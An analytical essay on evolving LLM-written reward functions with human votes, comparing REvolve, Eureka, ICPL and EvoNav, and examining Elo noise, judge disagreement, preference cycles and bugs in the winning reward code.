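A value of 0.6 isn't especially pessimistic. When Tang and colleagues used Elo to predict Chatbot Arena's votes, the average error was about what it would be if the favourite won 63% of the time. The formula also assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If the same trick fools all of them, adding judges only makes the panel more certain of the wrong answer.

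What do these errors do over several rounds? Imagine a very simple search in which each round pits a new program against its parent and keeps the winner. A share a of new programs are one step better than their parents, and the rest are one step worse. The search gains a step when the panel accepts a better program and loses one when it accepts a worse program, so the average progress per round is

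a·q − (1 − a)·(1 − q) = a + q − 1

The search improves only if q is greater than 1 − a. When half of all new programs are improvements, any panel that judges better than chance is good enough. A single judge then gains 0.10 steps per round and a panel of 25 gains 0.35. The single judge gains much more per vote, since 25 rounds with one vote each gain 2.5 steps. Many rounds with one vote each are therefore the best plan, provided that each round takes little time and computing power. REvolve does not meet that condition, because training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end processors.

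If only 10 of 100 new programs are improvements, a single judge accepts 6 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 bad ones, so the programs get worse on average. They still get worse with a panel of 25 judges, by about 0.05 steps per round. The panel would have to be right more than 90% of the time for the search to make progress.

Real searches are less fragile than this because many bad programs fail in obvious ways, and automatic gates remove them before anyone votes. A search that keeps a population also still has the parent after one bad decision. But the calculation is a reason to be slow to replace a program that has already done well. Suppose a new program has to win a majority of 11 votes, and then a majority of 11 fresh votes. If one new program in ten is an improvement, the search's gains and losses now roughly cancel out. Most programs fail the first round, so this takes an average of only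 14 votes per program, and it does better than a single round of 25 votes.

Picking the top-rated candidate from a large batch also favours lucky ones. If 16 equally good candidates each have four comparisons and every result is a coin flip, the chance that at least one wins all four is about two in three. That candidate's Elo rating would be about 1560, and it would look like a breakthrough. Comparing survivors again in later rounds brings such ratings back down.

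There is little evidence about noise over several rounds, and it again comes from Zhou and colleagues' model judge. The top-ranked program was correct on 23% of the hardest contest problems before any rewriting and on 42% after one round. The share then stayed there until the last round, which used ten comparisons per program instead of four, and after which it reached 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gain to the extra comparisons, but the programs had also been rewritten once more by then.

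They also tried the method on exam questions from many fields. The top-ranked answers improved in mathematics, biology and physics, but in the humanities and social sciences they went from 75% correct to 50%, a drop of two answers, since there were only eight questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that repeated selection amplifies noise when the judge is unreliable. I'm not sure noise fully explains the result, because across all fields only the top-ranked answer got worse, not the average answer in the population. Random mistakes would make the top answer no better than average. If it keeps getting worse while the average does not, the judge may be biased toward certain wrong answers.

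### Ratings from different groups and different times

When two candidates are compared, one gains the Elo points the other loses, so the average rating of a closed group stays at 1500. Elo therefore can't show which of two separately judged islands is doing worse. Bradley–Terry has the same problem, because only differences between its strengths are meaningful and no comparison links the two islands.

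Hazra and colleagues could not use Elo scores to compare their method with others because scores from separate searches had no common scale, so they had to pair the best policies from each method directly. Within a search, including a few of the same candidates on every island would link the islands' ratings. Each link would need several votes, because one mistaken vote on an island's only link would shift all of that island's ratings.

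Raters' standards can also rise during a search. A figure that stays upright may earn 8 out of 10 early on but only 3 twenty rounds later, so someone has to score the old candidates again. Hazra and colleagues instead compare candidates from different generations and update every candidate's rating, which lets them reuse all the earlier votes.

This fixes the scale, but judges can also change their minds about what matters. In the first rounds they may vote for whichever figure falls less often, and later for the one with the smoother stride. A Bradley–Terry fit to the full history gives both kinds of vote equal weight. Elo's sensitivity to order is useful here because recent votes count for more. A search could also give old votes less weight in the fit, or show judges a few old pairs again to check whether their choices have changed and the old votes are out of date.

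### When judges disagree

Judges can each be perfectly consistent and still produce a group preference that makes no sense. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard example with three judges and three candidates:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | a | b | c |
| Judge 2 | b | c | a |
| Judge 3 | c | a | b |

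Two of the three judges prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A search that keeps only the latest winner could replace a with c, c with b, and b with a, returning to where it started even though each replacement won its vote. A Bradley–Terry fit to all nine votes would sensibly give the three candidates equal strengths. Elo would put one of them ahead, depending on which comparison came last.

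It's hard to say how common such cycles would be among human judges of programs. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated random mixes of the six possible ways to order three options, and about 6% produced a cycle. A single judge's preferences can also form a cycle. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), the preferences of a small model, Llama 3 8B, formed cycles in 10.8% of cases, but this is weak evidence about people. Cycles may be more likely when several qualities compete. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy and running time as voters and found that cycles were widespread in the resulting rankings of language models.

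*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) describes a way to check whether one score per candidate fits the results. The test splits them into a part that such scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. Some cyclic component is harmless as long as the other part is larger, but if the cyclic part dominates, a single fitness score leaves out much of the pattern in the judgements. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) recovers several consistent orderings from pooled choices that look incoherent, though its data came from a language model's choices. Either method would probably need more votes than a small panel can supply.

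Vote totals often hide disagreement among judges. A 60–40 vote for a fast figure over a smooth one might mean that every judge slightly prefers the fast one but is unsure, or that 60% firmly want speed and 40% firmly want smoothness. Showing the same judges the same pair a day later would help distinguish these cases, since only unsure judges will switch.

Collecting more votes doesn't resolve a real difference in taste. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% unhappy every time, and giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The minority fares even worse in an evolutionary search. If the faster walkers win every vote, the smooth walkers eventually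 disappear from the population and nobody can vote for them any more.

It also matters who casts the votes. Barreto and colleagues study the training of reward models, but their result carries over to any average of human votes. With m judges who each give n votes, the typical error is proportional to

√((W/n + D) / m)

where W is how much each judge's own votes vary and D is how much the judges differ from each other. More votes from the same people shrink only the W part. Suppose a search wants to know how often people prefer smooth walking to fast walking, with W = 0.20 and D = 0.05. Five judges who give 160 votes each leave a typical error of 10 percentage points. Forty judges with 20 votes each bring it down to 4, and 800 judges with one vote each to just under 2, all for the same 800 votes. Recruiting and briefing 800 people costs something as well, so a few dozen judges may be the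 practical compromise.

If the judges' tastes really differ, the search can produce more than one winner. Barreto and colleagues use a reward model that learns a set of shared features and a separate weighting of them for each person, which can be estimated from a few of that person's choices. A simpler option for a search over programs is to give each group of like-minded judges its own island, which could produce a fast walker for one group and a smooth one for the other. Each island then gets only part of the votes, so selection within it is noisier. And if everyone has to use the same program, as with the rules for a car on a public road, somebody still has to decide whose preference counts.

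## What happened when human votes decided which reward programs survived?

In REvolve's simulated driving experiment, human votes decided which reward functions the search kept. In the final comparison, people liked the policy trained on the best reward function almost as much as human driving, with Elo ratings of 1575 and 1586 respectively. Hazra and colleagues also used the method to teach a simulated humanoid to run and a robot hand to open a door.

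### From 200 votes to the next generation

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reward functions in Python. Its prompt described the task and listed what the code could read from the simulator, such as the car's speed, its distance from the centre of the road and its recent steering. The prompt also gave tips, including keeping the total reward within a fixed range such as −1 to 1.

Each generation had 16 reward functions, and each was used to train a separate policy. Ten judges then each compared 20 pairs of clips, with 30 to 40 seconds per clip, and either picked the better clip or called a tie. This gave 200 comparisons per generation. Over seven generations, the search trained 112 policies and used about 1,400 comparisons.

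Human judging took much less time than training. A judge needs 20 to 27 minutes to watch 20 pairs, and all the viewing for seven generations totals 23 to 31 hours. Training the driving policies took 50 hours per generation on 16 processors, or about two weeks in total.

To create a new reward function, REvolve first picks an island at random, favoring those with higher average fitness, and then picks parents from that island based on their fitness. Half the time, GPT-4 mutates one component of a parent, such as the part that rewards smooth steering. Otherwise, it combines the best components of two parents (crossover). The prompt includes the boxes that the judges ticked for those parents.

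How much this favours popular programs depends on how the search converts ratings into the chance of becoming a parent. If that chance were proportional to the Elo rating, a program rated 1600 would be only 1.14 times as likely to become a parent as one rated 1400. Most of the selection would then come from the rule for keeping new programs.

That rule is fairly lenient, because a new program joins its island if its fitness is at least the island's average. If an island holds three programs rated 1540, 1500 and 1460, the average is 1500, so a new program rated 1505 joins even though it is well behind the best. Hazra and colleagues chose the average rather than the maximum to keep the population varied.

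They also say that an island's average fitness can only rise under this rule. This is true when a program joins, but Elo ratings keep changing afterwards. If newcomers on other islands beat an old program, its rating falls and can lower its own island's average.

The ratings are also noisy. With 200 comparisons and 16 new programs, each new program appears in about 12 comparisons if it always meets an older one, and in 25 if new programs only meet each other. If an island's average rating is 1500, a new program with a true rating of 1450 loses 57% of its comparisons with typical opponents, but at K = 32 it would still join the island about 25 to 30% of the time. Admitting weaker programs does limited harm, because the better ones stay on the island and can still become parents.

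REvolve reports using 13 islands, which is odd for a search this small. It assigns its first 16 programs to islands at random. On average, that would leave three or four islands empty and about five with a single program, so fewer than five would have the two programs needed for crossover. An empty island has no average fitness, so the search has no basis for picking it until a program migrates there. By the last generation, the islands would hold at most eight or nine programs each on average, and fewer after rejections. Either the search used fewer islands in practice or the islands contributed little in the early rounds.

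### How Eureka differs

Hazra and colleagues compare REvolve mainly with Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Eureka also has GPT-4 write a batch of reward functions and trains a policy on each. It then keeps only the best one, has GPT-4 improve it in several ways, and repeats. It selects the best one using a hand-written fitness function, so the user needs a formula for success before the search starts.

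In the example above, Eureka would have discarded the new program rated 1505 and the programs rated 1500 and 1460. If the top-rated program couldn't be improved further, Eureka would have no others to build on. REvolve trains the same number of policies but keeps more of the reward functions. According to Hazra and colleagues, this requires no extra computation.

Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka with a person's written comments on how a humanoid was running in place of its automatic feedback. The resulting gait was slower, but 15 of 20 people preferred it to the one from the automatic search. This small test used human comments but did not let votes decide which programs survived.

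### How one complaint changed the code

The appendix to the REvolve paper includes an example of a mutation. The judges had ticked collision avoidance, lane keeping, consistent speed and turn handling as good, and smooth steering as needing improvement. GPT-4 rewrote only the bonus for smooth driving.

The old bonus was exp(−c · s / 0.1), where s is the standard deviation of the car's steering actions and c is a constant. The new one is exp(−c · s² / 0.1²). GPT-4's reasoning was that squaring would forgive small corrections and punish erratic steering more heavily. With c = 1, the bonus changes as follows:

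| Variation in steering (s) | Old bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

This does what GPT-4 intended, but it also changes how much a car gains by improving. A car that already steers fairly well gains more than before, because going from 0.10 to 0.05 earns 0.41 instead of 0.24. A very jerky car gains less, because going from 0.30 to 0.20 earns only 0.02 instead of 0.09. Whether the change helps therefore depends on how jerky the car was to begin with, which a ticked box can't show. A comment such as "swerves hard at every junction" might have led to a different formula.

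The best driving reward that REvolve found doesn't have the squared term. It uses exp(−s / 0.1), the same form as before the mutation.

### What the winning programs reward

REvolve's reward functions are readable, and the best driving reward shows why somebody should read them.

As printed in the appendix, the reward program gives −100 for a collision and −10 for driving slower than 4.5 metres per second. Otherwise it adds up separate terms for speed, staying near the centre of the road and smooth steering. The last line limits the result to between −1 and 1, as a tip in the prompt suggests.

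Because of that last line, a crash and slow driving both lose exactly 1 point, although the code sets the crash penalty ten times higher. In the target range of 9 to 10.5 metres per second, the speed term alone is worth at least 1.5, so the total is cut to 1 unless the car hits something. A car at the right speed therefore gets full marks even if it weaves from side to side.

The position and steering terms affect the reward only when the car is outside the target range, because the speed term is worth 0.24 there. The policy may learn to steer well while getting up to speed and then continue to do so. Avoiding crashes also requires some steering control. Still, the code rewards smooth driving much less consistently than its comments suggest.

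The winners on the other tasks have similar problems. The best door-opening reward contains the term −exp(−d / 10), where d is the distance from the palm to the handle. This term is −1 when the hand is at the handle and about −0.95 when it is half a metre away, so it slightly favours keeping the hand away from the handle. A bonus of 100 for opening the door makes the mistake mostly harmless. In the best running reward, the term for a stable torso can lower the reward by at most about 0.013 points, while the speed term adds 0.76 at the speed the humanoid reached. Nothing else in the formula describes the more human-like run requested in the prompt.

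Automatic selection doesn't prevent such mistakes. In the best driving reward from REvolve Auto, the version of the system without human judges, four bonuses can add up to 4 before the same limit of 1 applies. Its "collision penalty" is a tiny positive number, though a later line overrides it.

These mistakes can survive because the judges vote on videos. A program loses no votes for a line that does nothing, or for a backwards term if a large bonus hides its effect. Readable code makes such flaws easier to find, but the judges weren't asked to read it.

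### How large were the wins?

An Elo gap is easier to interpret as a share of votes. For driving, the final ratings imply the following:

| | Elo rating | Expected share of votes against REvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 1586 | 51.6% |
| REvolve | 1575 | – |
| Eureka | 1499 | 39.2% |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 26.4% |

The 11-point gap means people would prefer human driving to REvolve's in about 52 of 100 comparisons. The 76-point gap means they would prefer REvolve's driving to Eureka's in about 61 of 100, a noticeable but modest advantage.

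A study needs about 170 direct comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference between a 61% preference and an even split. For a 51.6% preference, it needs nearly 8,000. The ratings are therefore compatible with human driving being somewhat better than REvolve's, about the same, or slightly worse.

The Elo calculation adds its own noise. At K = 32, a policy as good as its opponents typically ends up around 50 points above or below 1500 after 25 comparisons. More votes don't help much, because each new one still moves the rating by up to 32 points. If the final table used the same K and a single ordering of the votes, the 76-point lead over Eureka is only slightly larger than the typical noise in the difference between two ratings. The 178-point lead over the expert-written reward is much less likely to be noise.

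An important strength of the final comparison is that the judges, who preferred REvolve's driving to Eureka's, had not voted during the search. If the ten people who voted had also judged the result, a high rating might have meant only that REvolve had learned their particular tastes.

Hazra and colleagues also tried the reward functions in two new driving environments, one with marked lanes and a completely different landscape, and one with heavier traffic and several cars manoeuvring at once. REvolve did better than the expert-written reward in both, which is some evidence that the evolved code wasn't tied to one map. But the expert-written reward had the lowest rating in the table above, so beating it is a fairly easy test. The test also doesn't show whether REvolve would keep its lead over Eureka in these environments.

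### Did the votes do the work, or the comments?

The paper contains one comparison meant to show what people add. REvolve Auto keeps the islands, mutation and crossover, but replaces the votes with a hand-written fitness function and the judges' comments with automatic feedback. The best program from each version scored as follows:

| Task | Measure | REvolve | REvolve Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Hand-written score | 0.84 | 0.81 |
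| Running | Average speed | 5.67 | 4.71 |
| Opening a door | Hand-written score | 0.81 | 0.64 |

REvolve did better on all three tasks, but the improvement might have come from selecting better parents through human votes or from human comments helping GPT-4 write better code, since both changed at once. Separating these effects would take two more versions, one with human votes and automatic feedback and one with automatic scores and human comments.

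The search guided by human votes scored higher on these measures than one that selected directly for automatic scores. The written comments seem a more likely cause than the votes, because GPT-4 can use them to decide what to change, while votes from people watching a video should be a poor guide to an exact formula. The test of written comments in Eureka also supports this explanation. But noisy votes could have helped by keeping more variety in the population, and chance could explain a good deal of the difference.

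Chance is a serious possibility because Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds. The same reward function can produce quite different behaviour from one training run to the next, but the judges see only one policy trained on it. If that humanoid develops a graceful stride by luck, the reward function gets the votes, even though another policy trained on the same code might stumble. Training several policies on each surviving reward function would reveal this, but it would multiply the most resource-intensive part of the experiment.

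Comparing REvolve Auto with Eureka is a better test of the value of keeping a population, because neither uses human judges during the search. REvolve Auto did better on the hand-written measures. Human judges also ranked it above Eureka in the driving comparison, where it came third behind human driving and REvolve. Slides by Hazra and colleagues give the same order for human evaluation in general.

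The paper's results for running don't fit that order. Human judges rated Eureka at 1557 and REvolve Auto at 1514, which implies that people would prefer Eureka's run about 56% of the time. The gap is small enough to be noise, so it doesn't show that keeping a population is harmful. But REvolve Auto did better on the hand-written measure of running, and people still didn't prefer its run.

The paper also uses a hand-written fitness function to plot REvolve's progress across generations, which is awkward because the human judges were meant to avoid reliance on such a formula. Comparing separate searches does require a common scale, though, and the formula is also a useful independent check. REvolve's judges weren't voting on it, yet the scores rose, so the votes and comments weren't leading the search to absurd results. The formula can't measure improvements in driving that only people can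 recognise. New judges would have to compare the best policies from each generation to test for those.

### Replacing the judges with metrics

In ICPL, people pick the best and worst of each batch, but EvoNav, a more recent system for evolving reward functions, uses no human judges. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to cross a 12-by-12-metre square with up to 20 people walking around in it. The main aim was to avoid training a full policy for every candidate, the step that made REvolve so slow.

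EvoNav works in three stages. The first stage starts with eight candidate reward functions and evolves them for ten generations without training any policies. It scores each candidate by checking whether it ranks 1,000 recorded paths through 100 scenes in the same order as a simple rule, which puts reaching the goal first, then making progress, then avoiding collisions. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor. In the second stage, each reward function is used to train a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model uses the results to adjust the code. This happens 16 times. Only the third stage trains full policies, for ten million steps each, in three rounds of eight.

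EvoNav therefore needs 24 full training runs, compared with REvolve's 112. This shows how much of a search can take place before full training begins, but not that EvoNav is the better method, because the tasks are different. Most of the improvement in the robot's success rate had appeared by the end of the second stage.

The results below compare the final robot with three others in the harder of two settings, where the simulated people could change direction partway. All four used the same policy architecture. CrowdNav++ had a hand-designed reward function, while CARD and Eureka have a language model write one.

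| | Reached the goal | Hit someone | Time spent intruding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

"Intruding" here means moving into the places where people are about to walk. EvoNav's robot reached its goal most often and hit the fewest people, but it spent nearly twice as much time intruding as the robot with the hand-designed reward. In the easier setting, it spent almost three times as much, 8.9% of the time compared with 3.1%. It also stayed slightly closer to people in both settings.

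Zhao and colleagues list intrusion and distance as secondary measures, but the first-stage rule leaves both out. The simulated pedestrians don't react to the robot, so they never slow down or step aside. Real people would probably notice a robot that keeps cutting in front of them, even if it never touches anyone. Judges watching videos might have complained about this behavior in the first round.

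Nobody has tested whether they would have, and fewer collisions may well be worth some extra rudeness. But that is a judgement about what people want from a robot, and EvoNav's choice of metrics settles it before the search begins. The two approaches could be combined, with EvoNav's early stages screening the candidates using little compute and people then judging the 24 fully trained policies. Comparing every pair within each round of eight would take 84 comparisons, less than half the number REvolve used in a single generation.

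## How few human judgements can the search run on?

A search can run on a few dozen human judgements if the language model already writes fairly good candidates. ICPL and REvolve both evolve reward functions, but ICPL needs the equivalent of 49 comparisons for a whole search, while REvolve used about 1,400. Much of that reduction comes from information the model already contains before the judging starts. Older systems had no such information, and their designers learned a lot about how much judging people will tolerate.

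### Breeding pictures by eye

In 1986, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching figures called biomorphs. Each figure had a few numbers as genes, which set the number and angles of its branches. Dawkins picked figures he liked, the program changed their genes to draw new figures, and in time some looked like insects. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys about 250 papers on such systems and traces the research of the 1990s back to the biomorphs.

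The artist Karl Sims used the method to evolve equations, which are closer to programs. Each equation calculates the colour of every pixel in an image, and he selected equations by looking at their images. SBART, a similar system, shows 20 images at a time and breeds the next 20 from the user's favourites.

Takagi calls human fatigue the biggest remaining problem in the field. One person will usually judge at most 10 or 20 generations, and each generation can include only as many candidates as fit on a screen and the judge can remember. With 20 images per generation, that limits one person to 200 to 400 images.

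These limits do less harm than one might expect. People can't distinguish nearly identical images, so the search only has to reach a region where everything looks good, not a single best point. Takagi also cites simulations in which normal fluctuations in a person's ratings had little effect on the search.

Asking for ratings on a scale of five or seven levels instead of 100 significantly reduced judges' fatigue. The coarser ratings slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, and hardly anyone would sit through that many. Sounds and films tire people more than still images because judges have to remember the earlier ones, so it helped to let them replay the best sound so far. One algorithm made faster progress on test problems but did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces.

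The benefit also depended on the judge's experience. When people lit a 3D scene to give it a particular mood, choosing among evolved versions helped beginners but not experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly.

Picbreeder, a website for evolving images, got around the limit on generations by letting people continue each other's work. A user starts from random images or from one that someone else published, breeds it until satisfied, and publishes the result. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports over 7,000 published images from more than 140,000 generations. That is about 20 generations per image, so the average user didn't need unusual patience. But after a chain of ten such sessions, the last image has about 200 generations of ancestors.

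Earlier group systems mostly relied on voting. Secretan and colleagues argue that combining votes tends to produce mediocre results when tastes conflict. Picbreeder users don't have to agree, because two users can evolve the same image in different directions.

Picbreeder's users also didn't need a target. Some wanted a particular thing, such as an animal, while others followed whatever looked interesting, so a pick may not be a judgement of quality. If someone picks a lopsided walking figure because it moves in a way they haven't seen before, a search that treats the pick as a sign of quality will breed more lopsided figures. If the search stores the figure in an archive instead, it gains a new starting point without losing anything.

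Picbreeder had almost 90,000 visits, but most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything. Secretan and colleagues also concede that the method cannot match expert artists. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen paid people for their judgements instead of relying on enthusiasts.

### Where ICPL's 49 comparisons come from

Picbreeder spreads the judging over more people. A language model can instead reduce the judging needed, by writing a larger share of candidates that are worth looking at. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote six reward functions in each of five rounds, so a whole search had only 30 candidates.

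In ICPL, the model receives a description of the task and code from the simulated environment, and writes reward functions until six of them run. ICPL trains an agent on each function and records a video. A person picks the best and worst videos without writing any comments. For the next round, the model receives the code of the functions behind those two videos, a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and an instruction to build on the good function and not the bad one. It also receives the training records of earlier winners and a second model's description of how each winner differed from the one before.

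Yu and colleagues count the judge's work as if the person compared two videos at a time. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons, because each one eliminates a video. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds of nine comparisons make 45, and choosing among the five round winners takes four more, for a total of 49. With K candidates in each of N rounds, the number of comparisons is

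Q = N · [(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = 2N(K − 1) − 1

The search could run on even fewer comparisons. The judge doesn't need to pick the worst video in the fifth round, since no sixth round follows, and skipping this saves four comparisons. The judge could also split the six videos into three pairs, then find the best of the three winners and the worst of the three losers, which takes seven comparisons instead of nine. With both changes, the whole search would need 37.

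The person makes 11 choices, a best and a worst in each round and one at the end. If each clip lasts 30 seconds, watching all 30 clips once takes 15 minutes.

These choices carry very little information. Picking a best and a worst out of six has 30 possible outcomes, or 4.9 bits, so the whole search receives at most 27 bits from its judge, less than the 32 bits that four letters of ordinary text take up. That is too little to specify a reward function from scratch, so the choices can only steer a model that can already write roughly good ones.

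### Forty-nine comparisons against 15,000

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF. These three methods start with no knowledge of the task and train a reward model on the judge's comparisons instead of writing a reward function. PEBBLE rescores the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF builds on PEBBLE and also learns from pairs that nobody has judged, by treating the reward model's confident predictions as judgements.

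The judge in these tests was an error-free formula. For ICPL, the formula picked the programs with the highest and lowest task scores. The table shows each method's best score from five runs on four of the nine tasks. The quadcopter has to hover at a target, and its score is the negative of its distance from the target, so zero is perfect. The ant and the humanoid have to run as fast as possible, and the Shadow hand has to turn an object to a series of target positions.

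| Method | Comparisons | Quadcopter | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefPPO | 49 | −1.07 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| PEBBLE | 49 | −1.19 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| SURF | 49 | −1.20 | 0.87 | 2.41 | 0.23 |
| PrefPPO | 15,000 | −0.25 | 4.63 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | −0.23 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.25 |
| SURF | 15,000 | −0.27 | 7.86 | 3.53 | 0.32 |
| ICPL | 49 | −0.02 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |

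Every method got full marks on the two easiest tasks. On the other seven, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat all three other methods with 15,000. Yu and colleagues claim a saving of at least thirtyfold, which is about the ratio of 1,500 to 49, but the runs with 15,000 comparisons would support a claim of three hundredfold.

But neither ratio is good evidence of how well ICPL uses human judgement. On the Shadow hand, PEBBLE scored 0.26 with 49 comparisons and 0.25 with 15,000, so a shortage of comparisons can't have held it back. ICPL also had two advantages. Its model could read code from the environment, and each of its runs reported the best of 30 trained agents, while each run of the other methods trained only one.

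Eureka is a fairer comparison because it also has GPT-4 write the reward functions. Unlike ICPL, it gives the model each function's true task score. With six candidates per round, Eureka did about as well as ICPL. Picking the best and worst candidates therefore seems to guide the model about as well as exact scores do, as long as the picks are always right.

### What real judges changed

For the trials with real people, Yu and colleagues recruited seven volunteers, mostly graduate students. Five worked on tasks from the earlier tests and two on a new one. The researchers left out three tasks that GPT-4 could solve without feedback. They also left out one in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from a video whether it had obeyed.

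In the table below, "no feedback" means the best of 30 reward functions that GPT-4 wrote without any judgements. The last column shows how much of the simulated judge's improvement over no feedback remained when a real person did the judging.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated judge | Real person | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 | All |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 67% |
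| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 9% |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 34% |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 22% |

Except on the quadcopter, scores with a real judge were 4% to 19% lower than with the simulated one. Even the simulated judge's feedback had improved scores only modestly, so on the humanoid and the Allegro hand this loss cut the advantage over no feedback to about 1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

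These are again the best of five runs, and the runs varied a lot. With a real judge, the quadcopter's scores had a standard deviation of 0.29, so at least one run must have ended more than 0.5 from the target, although the best ended 0.018 away. Getting the best of five also requires running all five, which takes 249 comparisons, including the final choice between them.

The lower scores may also have causes other than human error. The trials with people used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. They also counted the score of a video the volunteer had picked, while the simulated runs counted the highest true score. Scoring the volunteer's pick is realistic, because a real user has no formula and has to choose by eye. For a fair test of what feedback adds, somebody would also have to choose by eye among the 30 programs written without it.

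One volunteer judging the humanoid missed the best runner in the first and fourth of five rounds, but the chosen runners' scores still rose from 4.5 to 7.0. In the first round, the six runners had true scores of 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9. The volunteer rejected two that mostly spun around and two that were slow. The remaining two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.5 over the one that scored 5.9.

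In the code of those five winners, the penalties for high force, awkward joint angles and large actions have the wrong sign, so they slightly reward what they should punish. Together they can change the reward by at most 0.06, which is too little to affect the running, so no viewer could have noticed the error. It survived every round for the same reason as the backwards term in REvolve's door-opening program.

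### Learning to jump

The new task, which had no ready-made reward, was to make a humanoid jump like a real human. Most commonly, the humanoid lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. It left the ground, so a formula that measured height would probably have selected it. Yu and colleagues report that programs based on this jump improved little in later rounds.

In the first round, the volunteer instead picked a figure that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. The volunteer had chosen the early figure for what it might lead to, as someone browsing Picbreeder might, and a simple score would have ruled it out. The search ran for six rounds instead of five and used the equivalent of 59 comparisons.

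Twenty other people then compared this jump with the best one from programs written without feedback, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If viewers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 400 tries. But all 20 people compared the same two selected jumps, so we can't tell from the vote how often a search would find a jump this good.

### Does the model learn from the judgements?

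ICPL's results would mean much less if GPT-4 could have written the best reward functions without feedback, so Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with the 30 programs written that way. With a simulated judge, ICPL's best score was 40% higher on the Shadow hand, 29% higher on the ant, 11% higher on the humanoid and 5% higher on the Allegro hand. ICPL also halved the quadcopter's distance from the target. There was no difference on the three easiest tasks.

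GPT-4 hadn't simply memorised the best answers. But on all seven of the harder tasks, the best programs it wrote without any feedback beat PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF trained with 15,000 comparisons. Most of the thirtyfold reduction in comparisons therefore comes from the model's prior knowledge rather than its use of the judgements.

A person without a scoring formula would still need 29 comparisons to find the best of the 30 programs. ICPL uses 20 more, all of them to pick the worst video in each round.

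It isn't clear that picking the worst video is worth the effort. In one test, Yu and colleagues showed the model only the winning program and its training values, leaving out the worst program, the records of earlier winners and the descriptions of how they differed. This version scored slightly higher than the full ICPL on the quadcopter and both hands, and about the same on the ant. It did worse on the humanoid and the robot dog, and only about half as well at opening a cabinet. The test removed three things at once and the scores are noisy, so it doesn't show how much the worst pick helps.

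If the judge picked only the best video in each round, the search would need 25 comparisons within the rounds and four between the winners. Choosing the best of 30 programs written without feedback also takes 29 comparisons, so steering the search would require no extra comparisons from the judge. It would take longer, because the judge has to wait several hours for new agents to train. Each search with a volunteer took two to three days.

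Better scores also don't prove that the model learns what the judge likes. Yu and colleagues point to rising scores over the rounds on the ant and the Shadow hand, the two tasks where ICPL gained most over no feedback. But any search that keeps its best program and tries variations on it should improve, even if the model infers nothing about why that program won. A simple test would be to give the model the winning code without saying that anyone preferred it. If the scores rose just as fast, selection alone could explain the rise.

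### One parent at a time

REvolve keeps a population of programs, whereas ICPL bases all six programs in each new round on the single winner of the previous one. It uses the worst program only as an example of what to avoid and discards the other four. The model still gets training records from earlier winners, but not their code. A bad choice therefore affects every later round, although the judge can go back to an earlier winner at the end.

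The volunteer judging the humanoid made a fourth choice that scored 6.36, lower than the third choice's 6.81. If the third winner had appeared next to the six new videos, the volunteer could have kept it as the parent. Including the previous winner in every round after the first would add four comparisons, but it would also remove the four at the end, because the last winner would be the overall winner.

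With only one parent, the search depends heavily on the first round. Yu and colleagues note that the results depend on how varied the first reward functions are. If none of the first six figures had tried to jump with both legs, the volunteer would have had nothing promising to pick. Adding six candidates to the first round requires six more comparisons, as many as adding another round in which the judge picks only the best. The larger first round may be the better choice when the model's early attempts look alike.

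### Pictures, sounds, games and interfaces

Reward functions are awkward to evolve with human judges, because each one needs hours of training before there is anything to watch. A program that draws a picture runs immediately, and 20 pictures fit on a screen. LLM-written drawings, tunes, games and interfaces seem natural candidates for human selection, but studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people select such code over several generations are hard to find, and there may not be any.

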